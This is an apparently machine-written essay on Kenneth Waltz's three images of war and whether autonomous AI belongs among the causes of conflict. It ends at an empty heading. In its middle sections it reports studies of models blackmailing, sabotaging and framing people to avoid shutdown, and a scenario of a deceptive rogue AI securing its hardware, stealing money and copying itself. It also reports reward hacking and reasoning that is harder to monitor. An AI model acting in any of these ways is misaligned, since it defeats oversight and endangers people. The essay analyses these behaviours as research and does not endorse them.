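# Waltz's three images of war and the place of autonomous AI among the causes of conflict

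## Waltz's three images of the causes of war

The three images of war are a scheme for sorting explanations of why states fight. In *Man, the State and War*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1959) found three answers among political philosophers to the question of where the main causes of war lie: human nature and conduct (the first image), the internal make-up of states (the second image), and a system in which states live side by side with no authority above them (the third image). He thought of the scheme in 1951, while cramming for a doctoral examination at Columbia University, when he saw that writers on the same subject kept contradicting each other because they were looking for the cause in different places.

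Autonomous artificial intelligence (AI), software that makes decisions on its own, raises a problem for this scheme that Waltz had no reason to consider. It is not a human being, a state or a system of states, yet it could conceivably take the place of any of them in an explanation of a war. Where it belongs depends on exactly what the images classify, which is easy to misunderstand.

Waltz first called his images "levels of analysis", the phrase that most later writers use, and changed the term on his wife's advice. He explained in a 2001 preface that talk of levels tempts people to think they may pick whichever level suits their topic. An image is a picture of how the world works, including a claim about which causes matter most. People who share an image can still disagree about nearly everything else. Someone who thinks war is inevitable because people are incurably bad holds the same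 image as someone who thinks war will end once people improve, because both trace war to human failings.

### The first image: human nature

According to the first image, wars result from selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity. Waltz divides its adherents into pessimists and optimists. His pessimists are Augustine, Spinoza, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist scholar of international politics in the mid-twentieth century.

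Spinoza's version shows the reasoning most clearly. He held that everyone acts to preserve himself. Perfectly rational people would see that they do this best by cooperating, so they would need no government. But passion regularly overpowers reason, and people fight. Spinoza thought states were natural enemies because they behave in the same way. Augustine and Niebuhr blamed a deeper flaw that affects the whole person, including reason.

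Pessimists prescribe restraint, by governments at home and by a balance of power abroad, while optimists want to change people. William James proposed drafting the young to mine coal and man ships, to redirect their warlike energy. Behavioural scientists of the 1940s and 1950s also made proposals. The psychologist Gordon Allport, for example, suggested that delegates to the United Nations walk through a nursery-school playground on the way to their meetings. Waltz pokes fun at this, but his serious objection is that such proposals assume a political authority able to carry them out, and no such authority exists between states.

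Waltz's main objection to the first image is that a search for causes tries to account for differences, and a factor that stays the same cannot account for them. He writes that human nature may have caused the war of 1914, but then it also caused the peace of 1910. Many things changed in those four years, but human nature did not. He compares the first-image pessimist to a runner who explains a defeat by saying "I ran too slowly". This explanation is true but unhelpful, and to learn anything useful one would ask about the runner's training, shoes and sleep.

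The pessimists tend to concede the point in practice. Niebuhr held that sin is the primary cause of conflict, but he also considered the faults of democracy far preferable to those of totalitarianism. Sin, which democrats and totalitarians share, could not support that judgment, so he based it, like most of his politics, on what he called secondary causes.

Waltz's argument rules out a fixed human nature as the explanation of why war comes and goes. It does not rule out differences between individuals, since a reckless chancellor may succeed a cautious one. Rolf (2025), in *What's wrong with these pictures?*, points to a related weakness. In 1959 Waltz dismissed agency as too constant to explain variation between war and peace, but in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he dismissed it as too varied to explain why war is a constant. Rolf calls this a fatal contradiction. That seems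 too strong, since the two arguments answer different questions and human nature can stay the same while leaders and governments change. Still, neither argument shows that individuals are unimportant. The first shows only that what is constant about them cannot explain why war comes and goes, and the second only that what varies cannot explain why it persists.

### The second image: the make-up of states

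The second image places the causes of war inside the state. The sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin thought that a ruler could best prevent civil war by finding his subjects a foreign enemy, and in 1861 the American secretary of state, William Seward, recommended a similar policy to Abraham Lincoln, suggesting Spain and France as possible enemies. Most second-image writers, though, have focused on the more hopeful idea that if bad states make wars, good states would live in peace. They disagree about what makes a state good. For Immanuel Kant a good state was a republic under law, for Karl Marx it depended on who owned the means of production, and for Woodrow Wilson it was a democracy that governed a self-determining nation.

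In the second image, the remedy for war is to reform states, and Waltz first asks who would do it. Liberals such as the English politician Richard Cobden expected reform to come with time and favored staying out of other countries' affairs. Woodrow Wilson was less patient and more willing to intervene. Waltz objects that a state that tries to reform others acts as judge in its own case, and its opponents do the same, so wars for justice grow larger than wars for territory.

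Waltz doubts that peace would follow even if the reform succeeded everywhere, and several historical cases support his doubt. In 1849 Cobden attributed the danger of war to the despotisms of Russia and Austria, but within a few years England was fighting Russia, though nobody had attacked England. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1891 that a socialist France and a socialist Germany would have no quarrel over Alsace-Lorraine, but communist Yugoslavia later broke with communist Russia.

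Waltz's examples rest on a more general argument. Liberals hoped that world opinion would settle disputes between states as courts settle disputes between citizens, but courts work because somebody can compel the loser to obey. Without compulsion, order depends on every party being almost perfect and being sure that the others are too, which no reform of states could achieve. This is a good argument against expecting better governments to bring perpetual peace, but a weaker one against the more modest claim that some kinds of state fight less than others. Waltz himself accepts that some forms of the state may be more peacefully inclined.

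### The third image: anarchy and the stag hunt

The third image holds that if good people and good states can still end up at war, part of the cause must lie in the conditions under which they meet. The condition that matters is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements. Anarchy in this sense does not mean disorder, and it may be quiet for decades. Waltz finds the idea in Thucydides, who traced the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta, but he takes its full statement from Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

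Rousseau imagined a group of hungry people at a time before government, and Waltz's retelling puts their number at five. A fifth of a stag would satisfy each of them, so they agree to trap one together. When a hare comes within reach of one man, he grabs it and eats, and the stag escapes through the gap he left.

Spinoza would say that passion got the better of him. He might have reasoned that he would gain more over a lifetime from a habit of cooperation. But he could also reason that the man at the next post may see a hare too, and that if this man leaves, he will get nothing by staying. Suppose a share of the stag is worth two hares, the stag escapes if anyone leaves, and each man believes that every other man has, independently, an 80 per cent chance of staying. The chance that all four others stay is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so waiting is worth about 0.82 of a hare, less than the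 one hare he could catch now. Waiting is the better choice only if he thinks each companion has more than about an 84 per cent chance of staying. With nine companions, he would need about 93 per cent. In Rousseau's story a hare fills a man as well as a share of the stag does, which makes the temptation to leave even stronger.

All five hunters want the stag, but any of them might chase a hare instead, even though none is greedy or confused. Waltz concludes that harmony without an enforcer requires each hunter to be rational and to be able to assume that the others are too. He summarizes the lesson as "in anarchy there is no automatic harmony."

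Waltz finds the same pattern in trade. Two countries would both gain from free trade, but under common conditions one can gain a little more by imposing a tariff, and the other can then recover part of its loss by imposing one too. Each tariff slightly helps the country that imposes it but lowers their combined income, and they end up poorer than they began. A government can stop this kind of contest among firms in its own country, but countries have no government above them to stop it.

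By the same reasoning, a state that would prefer peace may still attack because it cannot be certain that its neighbour will not attack first. Rousseau thought this was true of good states as well as bad ones. A republic may perfectly express the general will of its citizens, but to the rest of the world that will is one particular interest among many. Kant, by contrast, hoped that republics would obey a common law without being forced to.

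Rousseau's remedy for war was a European federation with a legislature, an army to enforce its laws, and no right of exit. Waltz accepts Rousseau's diagnosis and the logic of his remedy but rejects the remedy itself. He argues that the more varied a society's members are, the more force it takes to hold them together, and that an attempt to unite the world might cause the war it was meant to prevent or end in a tyranny worse than the danger of war.

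### Permissive and immediate causes

The objection that refuted the first image also applies to the third. Europe had no government above its states in either 1910 or 1914. If a constant cannot explain a change, anarchy cannot explain why war broke out in 1914 and not in 1910.

Waltz accepts this and responds by distinguishing two senses of "cause". A permissive cause is a condition that lets wars happen without setting off any particular one. An immediate cause, which he also calls an "efficient cause", is the act, motive or policy that brings about a particular war. He illustrates the distinction with bank robbery. Wanting a million dollars does not make a person rob a bank, but if banks were easier to rob, the same desires would lead to many more robberies. We explain a particular robbery by the robber's motives and circumstances, and the general rate of robbery by the locks and the police.

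Anarchy, the third image, is the absence of an authority above states that could stop them from fighting. In Waltz's summary of Rousseau, "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them." Why one state attacks another at a given time depends on its location, power, type of government, history and leaders. These immediate causes belong to the first and second images. We need those two images to identify the forces at work among states, and the third, which describes the setting in which states act, to judge what those forces will lead to.

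The permissive cause can also, in effect, create an immediate one. If state B attacks state A because it covets one of A's provinces, greed is the immediate cause, and anarchy, the permissive cause, only means that nothing stops it. But A may attack B today because it fears what B could do in ten years. That fear is an immediate cause, and it exists only because no authority will protect A then.

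Waltz therefore warns that removing one cause of war can do harm, contrary to what reformers assume, because the effect of a peaceful gesture depends on what everybody else is doing at the time. His example is that as the Western democracies of the 1930s grew more inclined to peace, Hitler grew more belligerent.

*Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009), a close rereading of Waltz's book, identifies several conceptual and logical errors in his argument for the third-image conclusion and links them partly to the unsolved problem of how to integrate the three images. The bank example suggests one possible weakness, since it shows that removing the police would increase robberies but not that the police matter more than people's desires do. A reader who concludes from the book that anarchy is the "real" cause of war goes beyond what the distinction between permissive and immediate causes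 supports. That distinction supports the narrower but still useful claim that anarchy explains why war remains possible, whatever else changes.

### Structure, units and polarity

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz rebuilt the third image as a theory. He replaced the loose phrase "state system" with *structure*, meaning how the units of a system are arranged in relation to one another. Units are the actors whose interactions make up the system, and for Waltz they are states.

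Donnelly (2023), in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure*, lists the three parts of structure as ordering principle, functional differentiation and distribution of capabilities. The ordering principle is hierarchy if someone rules the units, as in a country, and anarchy if no one does, as in the international system. Functional differentiation is whether the units do different jobs. Courts and armies do within a country, but under anarchy every state has to provide its own defence, raise its own taxes and make its own laws, so Waltz treats states as alike in function. The distribution of capabilities is how power is spread among the units, which he measures by polarity, the number of great powers. The first two parts don't change while anarchy lasts, so international structures can differ only in their distribution of capabilities.

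This gives the third image a variable, which Waltz (1988) uses in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* to compare periods. In 1914 Europe had several great powers of roughly equal weight, and each depended heavily on its allies. When Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow, because its partner's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of the continent. In 1956 Britain and France tried to draw the United States into their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. The United States refused and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, at no great risk, because in a world of two great powers it hardly depended on either ally. The typical danger is miscalculation when there are many great powers and overreaction when there are two. Waltz thinks overreaction is the lesser evil, because it mostly wastes money on arms and at worst leads to limited wars.

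Polarity may help to explain why one era is more dangerous than another, but it cannot explain individual wars, and Waltz does not claim that it does. The same great powers faced each other in 1910, when they were at peace, and in 1914, when they went to war. To explain a particular war, he says, we must still look at the situations, characters and interactions of the states involved. He attributes the long peace between the United States and the Soviet Union partly to structure, but he also gives much of the credit to nuclear weapons, a technology that he counts as a change in the units.

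Donnelly argues that Waltz's three-part definition describes political structures neither accurately nor fruitfully. The criticism has some basis, because great powers do managerial work that small states do not, which conflicts with the idea that all units do the same job. Counting great powers also leaves out relations between the strong and the weak, because it records only where capabilities are concentrated. Newcomers such as firms or machines, however capable, are not counted until someone has argued that they are units.

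### Kinds of actor and locations of cause

Waltz's three images classify the causes of war by where they are located, not by the kind of actor involved, such as an individual, state or firm. One kind of actor can therefore be involved in causes under more than one image, and one image can cover causes involving several kinds of actor. Readers often mistake the images for a list of actors (individuals, states, and the system), and the labels encourage this mistake.

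Waltz's images classify explanations of war by where they locate the cause, whoever the actor is. The hunters in the stag hunt are individuals, yet their story is Waltz's model of the third image because he explains the loss of the stag by their situation rather than their characters. Germany in 1914 was a state, but observers explained its conduct through all three images. One can point to leaders who gambled that a united opposition would not form. Most English liberals blamed the militarist and authoritarian character of the German state. G. Lowes Dickinson, himself a liberal, blamed the international system and denied that any single state was guilty, for which both liberals and socialists attacked him. Similarly, a firm might slash its prices because its owner is ruthless, because its bonus scheme encourages it, or because its rivals have already cut theirs.

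Waltz separately considers what makes something an actor. A state is an abstraction, and he concedes that speaking of one as acting offends common sense. Following Rousseau, he allows it when either loyalty binds the citizens so closely that they stand behind a common policy, or some power within the state is so firmly established that its decisions pass for the state's. Both tests concern how a body reaches and upholds decisions, not what it is made of.

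Asking where AI fits among the images means asking both what kind of actor it is, if it is one at all, and where the cause of its conduct lies.

An autonomous AI pursues goals over many steps and chooses its own means without a person approving each one. An example is a program that keeps an army supplied and is free to place orders, reroute convoys and revise its plans as conditions change. A program that answers a single question and stops is not autonomous. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees, and a system can have it whether or not it is conscious. The system's goals may be ones its operator gave it or ones its makers never intended.

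If a state puts an autonomous AI system in charge of defending a border and the system fires first, an investigator might trace the shot to a disposition it acquired in training, or to a ministry that issued vague orders and reviewed nothing. She might also trace it to a rivalry in which each side automated its defences because it feared the other's speed, the sort of shared pressure that writers on AI call structural risk. The same system fired in each case, but the remedies are very different. The first cause calls for retraining the system, the second for reorganising the ministry, and the third for negotiating with the rival.

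The same cause can also motivate different actors. Fear of a first strike can motivate a general or a cabinet, and it could motivate an AI that controlled its own resources and that states had to bargain with. In all three cases, the explanation would belong to the third image.

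## AI as an individual decision-maker

A first-image explanation traces a war involving an autonomous AI to what a particular model wants, believes or is disposed to do. Here, a model "wants" an outcome if it steers towards it and changes its methods when it meets an obstacle, as a chess program does in pursuing checkmate, whether or not it has feelings. If a border-defence system fires first because its training left it too ready to treat movement as attack, blaming the war on that disposition is the same kind of explanation as blaming it on a reckless chancellor.

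The best argument for treating AI as an individual decision-maker comes from a test that historians apply to leaders. They ask whether a different person in the same post, facing the same rival, would have acted differently. They can only guess, because a crisis like that of July 1914 can't be repeated. AI researchers can run the test by putting a model into a situation, recording what it does, and then putting a different model, or the same model after more training, into the same situation.

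The AI company Anthropic tested its Claude models with fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles office email learns that the company plans to wipe it and that the employee responsible for the wipe is having an affair, which the model can threaten to expose. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports results averaged over three kinds of dilemma, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time before further training and about 1 per cent of the time after it. Because the temptation was the same both times, the difference must lie in the model.

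An AI system may also produce a result that nobody else wanted. When a general attacks on orders, the orders explain much of his decision. When a system pursues an aim that neither its makers nor its users intended, their intentions cannot explain the aim, though their carelessness may explain why it survived. Such conduct already occurs outside the laboratory. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, and he writes that investigations of these incidents often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" or what in its surroundings drove the decision. An investigator who attributes the decision to the model's thinking has given a first-image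 explanation.

### Misalignment as an internal cause

Misalignment usually means a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its makers or users intended. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes it in a scheme that groups AI risks by four kinds of cause. Malicious use, such as a terrorist cult designing a pathogen with AI, has an intentional cause. An AI race, in which competition pushes states and firms to deploy unsafe systems, has an environmental or structural cause. Accidents in the organisations that build AI have an accidental cause. Rogue AI, meaning systems that pursue goals against human interests, has an internal cause.

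Waltz's images fit this scheme fairly well. The AI race belongs to the third image, and accidents from a poor safety culture resemble the second, with a firm in place of a state. Malicious use belongs to the first image, with a human as the individual at fault. Rogue AI also belongs there, but the individual at fault is the machine.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe several ways in which the internal fault could arise. One is proxy gaming, in which a system satisfies the measurable goal its designers set but misses the goal they had in mind. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that also awarded points for hitting targets. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set itself on fire and never finished the race, but it scored more than it would have by racing properly. Another is goal drift,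 in which a system that keeps learning might acquire new goals, much as people who first want money for what it buys often come to want it for itself.

The most worrying case combines an unintended goal with deception. In a story by Hendrycks and colleagues, a company tests a new system for bad behaviour and retrains it until it passes. But the system has acquired a goal of self-preservation and learned to pretend to comply. It stays helpful until so many people depend on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, and then it secures its hardware against being switched off. This is a first-image story because the same company, with the same tests and customers, would have suffered no disaster if the system had had a different goal.

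The 2023 paper describes its discussion of rogue AI as more speculative than the rest. Lindsey's incidents make the category less speculative, but they do not settle whether "internal" is the right word for all of it.

The argument about power is harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an agent may seek power without any *animus dominandi*, or lust for power, a term made familiar by Morgenthau, one of Waltz's first-image pessimists. An agent that wants only to survive has reason to seek power if others might attack it and it cannot rely on anyone to retaliate on its behalf. This is third-image reasoning because it explains the agent's behavior by the absence of a protector. Better training could remove the boat-racing agent's defect, but an agent that arms itself because nobody will protect it may have no defect, and a replacement that also cared about surviving would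 face the same incentive.

### Training a model's character

First-image optimists hoped to prevent war by improving people. The corresponding remedy for AI is to train a model's character, as Anthropic tries to do with Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have, and is used in its training. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, treats the document, which is more than 20,000 words long, as a programme of moral education. He also notes that it sets up a hierarchy with Anthropic at the top, followed by the businesses that deploy Claude and then the people who use it.

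*Teaching Claude Why* is the most direct evidence on whether such an education works. The researchers first asked why the Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, but concluded that the main problem was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat, while the dilemmas required the model to act by itself through software tools. In situations the safety training didn't cover, the model followed expectations from the text it had first learned from, which includes much science fiction about dangerous machines. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

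The researchers first tried the obvious fix, training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar dilemma and declined the unethical option, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new transcripts with temporary instructions that drew out more explicit ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still declined in these transcripts, but explained its reasons better. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set lowered it to about 1 per cent.

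In a different set of transcripts, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model never practises resisting temptation itself. About three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of dilemmas. This result depended on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrating the conduct alone, and that doing both seems to work best.

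Researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, few of which concerned blackmail. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

These results are encouraging for the first-image remedy, but good test scores can be misleading. The same work reports that after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas much like those in the test, its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. In situations far from its training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader moral training. A developer can therefore train a model to pass a test without much improving its character, and the test will then no longer reveal the problem. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the dilemmas, but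 the researchers say they still cannot rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic action.

Other laboratories' results are less favourable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to shape a model's behaviour by training it on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model worse in settings close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason through problems. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. OpenAI's documents, model and tests differed from Anthropic's, so the findings do not contradict each other outright, but they suggest that success depends on details of the method that nobody yet understands well. Kutasov's team say they cannot fully explain why their own documents worked.

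Researchers can often correct a fault that they can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each attempt took about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods reduced the faults significantly and outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against and on models more than four times as large. But good tests already existed for these faults, and there is unlikely to be one for a disposition that might start a war.

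Lindsey's judgement in December 2026 was broader and more pessimistic: alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why*, published by the same company seven months earlier, is compatible with this, since it showed that some training carries over to unfamiliar situations, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. Lindsey's point matters more for preventing war, because a developer can write thousands of imaginary crises, but a real confrontation between nuclear powers will differ from all of them, and there will be no second attempt.

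### Waltz's objections

Waltz's main objection to the first image, the argument from constancy, is much weaker when applied to AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have measurably different dispositions, and a modest amount of training can greatly change a single model. If a war broke out soon after a state replaced one model with another, the replacement would be a plausible candidate for its cause. This explanation would be more informative than "I ran too slowly" because investigators could then examine the training data, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced the blackmail to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat.

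Part of the constancy argument still applies to AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in existence, because it cannot fetch coffee otherwise. The argument works for almost any goal, so it is a powerful warning but a weak explanation of particular wars. If nearly every capable agent has some reason to preserve itself and gain power, then this tendency, like self-preservation in Spinoza's account of human beings, would be present in peacetime as well as in war. A first-image explanation of a particular war must identify something that distinguishes one model from another.

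Variety among AI models also poses a problem for the first image. In 1979, as Rolf stresses, Waltz made the opposite argument, that agents vary too much to explain why war persists. If states came to rely on dozens of models with very different characters and wars continued at much the same rate, the character of one model might explain a particular war, but the persistence of war would need another explanation. The first image works better for AI than for human nature, but only in explaining why a war broke out when and where it did.

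Waltz also complained that schemes for improving people assume an authority able to carry them out. A single model's developer has that authority. It chooses the data, sets the rewards and can withdraw the model from service, which gives it more control over the model than any government has over its citizens' characters. But Anthropic's constitution applies only to Anthropic's models. No authority can make every developer in every country give its models a moral education, and a state that believes a gentle model would put it at a disadvantage can commission a more aggressive one.

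Waltz's argument that good individuals can still fight under anarchy applies almost fully to AI. Two rival states could hand their missile defences to models of excellent character that aim to avoid war. Each model would have a few minutes to decide whether a radar signal is an attack, and would have to take into account that waiting too long could mean losing everything. Like the hunters in the stag hunt, each would also have to consider what the other will do, which it could not work out from its own good character.

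In his 2001 preface, Waltz wrote that reliable peace among states under anarchy would require their "uniform and enduring perfection". Present training does not make AI models uniform, enduring or perfect in this sense. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of tempting situations has about a 63 per cent chance of misbehaving at least once in a hundred of them, if the situations are independent. The 1 per cent rate comes from artificial dilemmas and does not predict how models would behave in a real crisis. Training also varies between developers because they want different things.

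"Enduring" may be the hardest condition to meet. The ease with which developers can change a model answers the constancy argument against the first image, but it also makes a good model less reassuring to a rival. A general's temperament is fairly stable, whereas a state can retrain its model overnight or give it new instructions. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, a short instruction to stop at nothing increased misconduct. A rival that was satisfied a model was cautious would therefore have no guarantee that it would still be cautious the next day.

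A defender of the first image might answer that models are easier to inspect than people. Developers can read a model's written reasoning and examine its internal activity, and nobody can do either with a foreign minister. If rivals could continuously check each other's models, they might be able to rely on the models' good character. But recent developments suggest that inspection is getting harder. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with better inspection tools, few governments would open a military system to an enemy's inspectors.

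A model with good character may also leave decisions about war to humans. Developers want models to accept legitimate human oversight, and the model in Kutasov's experiments that declined to blackmail Kyle reasoned that the company was entitled to shut it down. A model with that disposition will not start a war for its own purposes, but it will tend to defer to a cabinet whose members may fear what a neighbour will be able to do in ten years. Character is still important. One model might wait for a second radar reading where another would fire, and wargame experiments with language models give some idea of how much such differences matter. But training every model well would remove one set of immediate causes and leave the permissive cause in place.

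### Offices and resources

Another objection is that individuals matter to war only when they hold an office or control resources, so perhaps the office is the real cause. Millions of people have violent dispositions, but hardly any of them start wars. Likewise, an AI model with harmful goals that only answers questions about recipes would not threaten peace. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the damage a rogue system could do would depend on its power.

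Their own opening example helps answer the objection. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine had lost radio contact, and its crew did not know whether war had begun. It carried a nuclear torpedo, which could be launched if the captain and the political officer agreed. Both did. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. Any other submarine in the area, they write, would have launched the torpedo.

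Arkhipov's judgement mattered because of his rank. An equally calm sailor of low rank would probably have changed nothing. But the captain also held high rank, and he was ready to fire, so the explanation has to include each man's disposition as well as his office. This is true of every first-image explanation, including those that blame kings and chancellors, and is not a special weakness of the AI case. A first-image account of an AI-caused war is therefore incomplete until it explains how the model came to be in a position to do harm.

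Part of the explanation will often lead back to people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a future in which humans gradually hand over more decisions to AI systems that begin to misbehave only years later. The model's disposition would explain the misbehaviour, but ministries, firms and the competition between them would explain the handover. Because a developer can run many copies of a model, such a handover could also put the same disposition into thousands of decision-making posts at once, which has never happened with a human official.

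An AI might instead acquire power by its own efforts. The same paper suggests that a rogue system could steal cryptocurrency, copy itself to poorly monitored data centres, hire people to guard its hardware, and offer advanced weapons to weaker states in return for protection. In that case the AI's disposition would explain both how it got its resources and how it used them, and the objection would fail. The exploits against real systems that Lindsey mentions show that models can take the kind of hostile action that would begin such a plan. A system that completed the plan would have its own money, hardware and allies, and states would have to deal with it much as they deal with one another.

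## AI as part of the states and firms that use it

Most of the AI systems that armies use today have no money or allies of their own. They sort intelligence, help draft plans and steer drones, and they belong to a ministry or come from a firm under contract. Many scholars therefore treat AI as no more a party to a conflict than a radar network is. They think AI matters because it changes how a state decides whether to fight, which is a second-image claim. An investigator who accepted that claim would examine the ministry behind the border-defence system before the system's own disposition.

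Erskine and Miller (2026) give the fullest recent treatment in *Computer says, "war"*, which introduces a collection of 13 articles on AI and the decision to go to war. They describe two ways AI can enter that decision. A state can let an automated defence act by itself, for example in answering a cyberattack, so that a machine's response starts the war. Or people can make the decision with predictions and recommendations from a decision-support system. They think existing technology is enough for both and call the development inevitable, though they concede that their argument is still speculative.

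### From advice to war

Intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyse information, and Erskine and Miller mention reported tests of systems that try to predict an adversary's attacks. Suppose a cabinet has to decide whether a neighbour that is massing troops is about to attack, and an AI system compares the troop movements with past cases and reports that an attack is likely. The report passes through several offices on its way to a minister, and officials in each are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. By the time the minister reads it, four offices may appear to have reached the same conclusion independently when all four have relied on the same output.

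The forecast can also seem more certain than it is. Because preparations for war are rare, even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the neighbour prepares a real attack in one month out of 200, and the system detects 90 per cent of real preparations but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of quiet months. Over 2,000 months, it would correctly flag 9 of the 10 real preparations and wrongly flag about 100 quiet months, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. A minister told that the system catches 90 per cent of attacks could easily believe that an alarm meant a 90 per cent chance of one. The mistake would matter most to a government thinking of striking first, because its whole case would rest on the forecast.

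Leaders may also come to feel that the decision is not fully theirs. Erskine and Miller attribute this partly to language models, which imitate deliberation so well that people credit them with judgement and even responsibility. Their argument does not depend on their view that the models only predict the next symbol and cannot reason, which is a low estimate of systems that now carry out long tasks and revise their own plans. A leader can shift responsibility onto a capable adviser as easily as onto a poor one, and a long record of good advice makes further checks seem like a waste of time.

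Speed then leaves no time to object. If a rival's systems react in seconds, a ministry that takes an hour to consult its lawyers and diplomats looks negligent, and it will be tempted to shorten the consultation or drop it. Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar whose article Erskine and Miller introduce, imagines an encounter between autonomous underwater vehicles that escalates into war, partly because one of them cannot interpret a warning shot, which a human captain would probably have recognised as a message. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, found a precedent in the outbreak of war in 1914, which Breaking Defense (2018) describes as a case of operators losing control of a complex technological system they only partly understood.

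Governments usually answer that they will keep a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person does. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller reply that a leader may remain formally in charge while merely endorsing outputs that nobody can audit. The United States also has 18 intelligence organisations, and if each builds its own system, the president could receive conflicting advice during a crisis. Erskine and Miller regard this as a further complication, but it might help by giving the president a reason to doubt the systems that disagree.

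Not all the contributors to the collection expect AI to worsen decisions. The philosopher Karina Vold argues that decision-support systems could help commanders compare courses of action and compensate for fatigue and emotion. A state that judged its rivals more accurately might avoid some wars caused by miscalculation. Most of the collection's arguments rest on scenarios and on experience with automation in other fields. An experiment by Paul Lushenko tests what leads US officers to trust AI in strategic decisions, but trust expressed in a survey may not carry over to a decision to attack. The ways AI could worsen decisions are plausible, but nobody yet knows how often they occur or whether the benefits outweigh them.

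The proposed remedies are second-image reforms. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body whose members would accept responsibility for decisions shaped by AI, and Yee-Kuang Heng wants governments to train decision-makers and challenge groupthink. Waltz's objection to such reforms applies to both, since a state cannot make its rivals reform too and may fear that careful procedures will slow it down. International talks have so far helped little. According to Erskine and Miller, a declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023 dealt only with weapons systems. A non-binding document that 61 states supported in 2024 went somewhat further by mentioning the risks of miscalculation and escalation.

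### Who bears the cost of war

Kant thought that republics would hesitate to go to war because the citizens whose consent they needed would have to fight the war and pay for it. Autonomous weapons weaken this restraint because, if a government can send machines instead of soldiers, fewer families have a reason to ask whether the war is worth fighting.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that robots allow a state to separate killing from dying. His main concern is how this affects the enemy's calculations. War is partly a test of how much each side will suffer for what it wants, and a state that fights with robots reveals almost nothing about that, because it "literally has no skin in the game". Its opponent may test its resolve in other ways, such as attacking civilians, spreading the war to places without robots, or dragging it out.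 Lindsay sees some evidence of this in American drone campaigns.

Together, the two arguments suggest that citizens could suffer heavily from a war that they allowed because they expected it to burden them little. Kant's restraint depends on the burdens that people expect at the start, so burdens that emerge only later would not prevent the war. The effect should be weakest against a nuclear power, since its missiles would threaten the whole population however few soldiers took part. It should be strongest in small wars against weak opponents, which fits Lindsay's expectation that automation will bring long, limited conflicts in which civilians suffer.

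Citizens also restrain governments by demanding reasons. Erskine and Miller warn that a state whose decision rested on an opaque system might be unable to explain or even understand why it went to war. Sarah Logan, another contributor to their collection, observes that Western bureaucracies leave records of their deliberations, which investigators can use to hold decision-makers to account. Where AI has replaced some of those records, she suggests borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, which can apportion responsibility without complete records.

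In authoritarian states, AI may make public opposition a weaker restraint on war. Lindsay expects AI to be especially useful for censorship and surveillance, where a regime has plenty of data and knows what it wants. A government that can easily find and silence its critics has less to fear from an unpopular war.

### Why institutions limit automation

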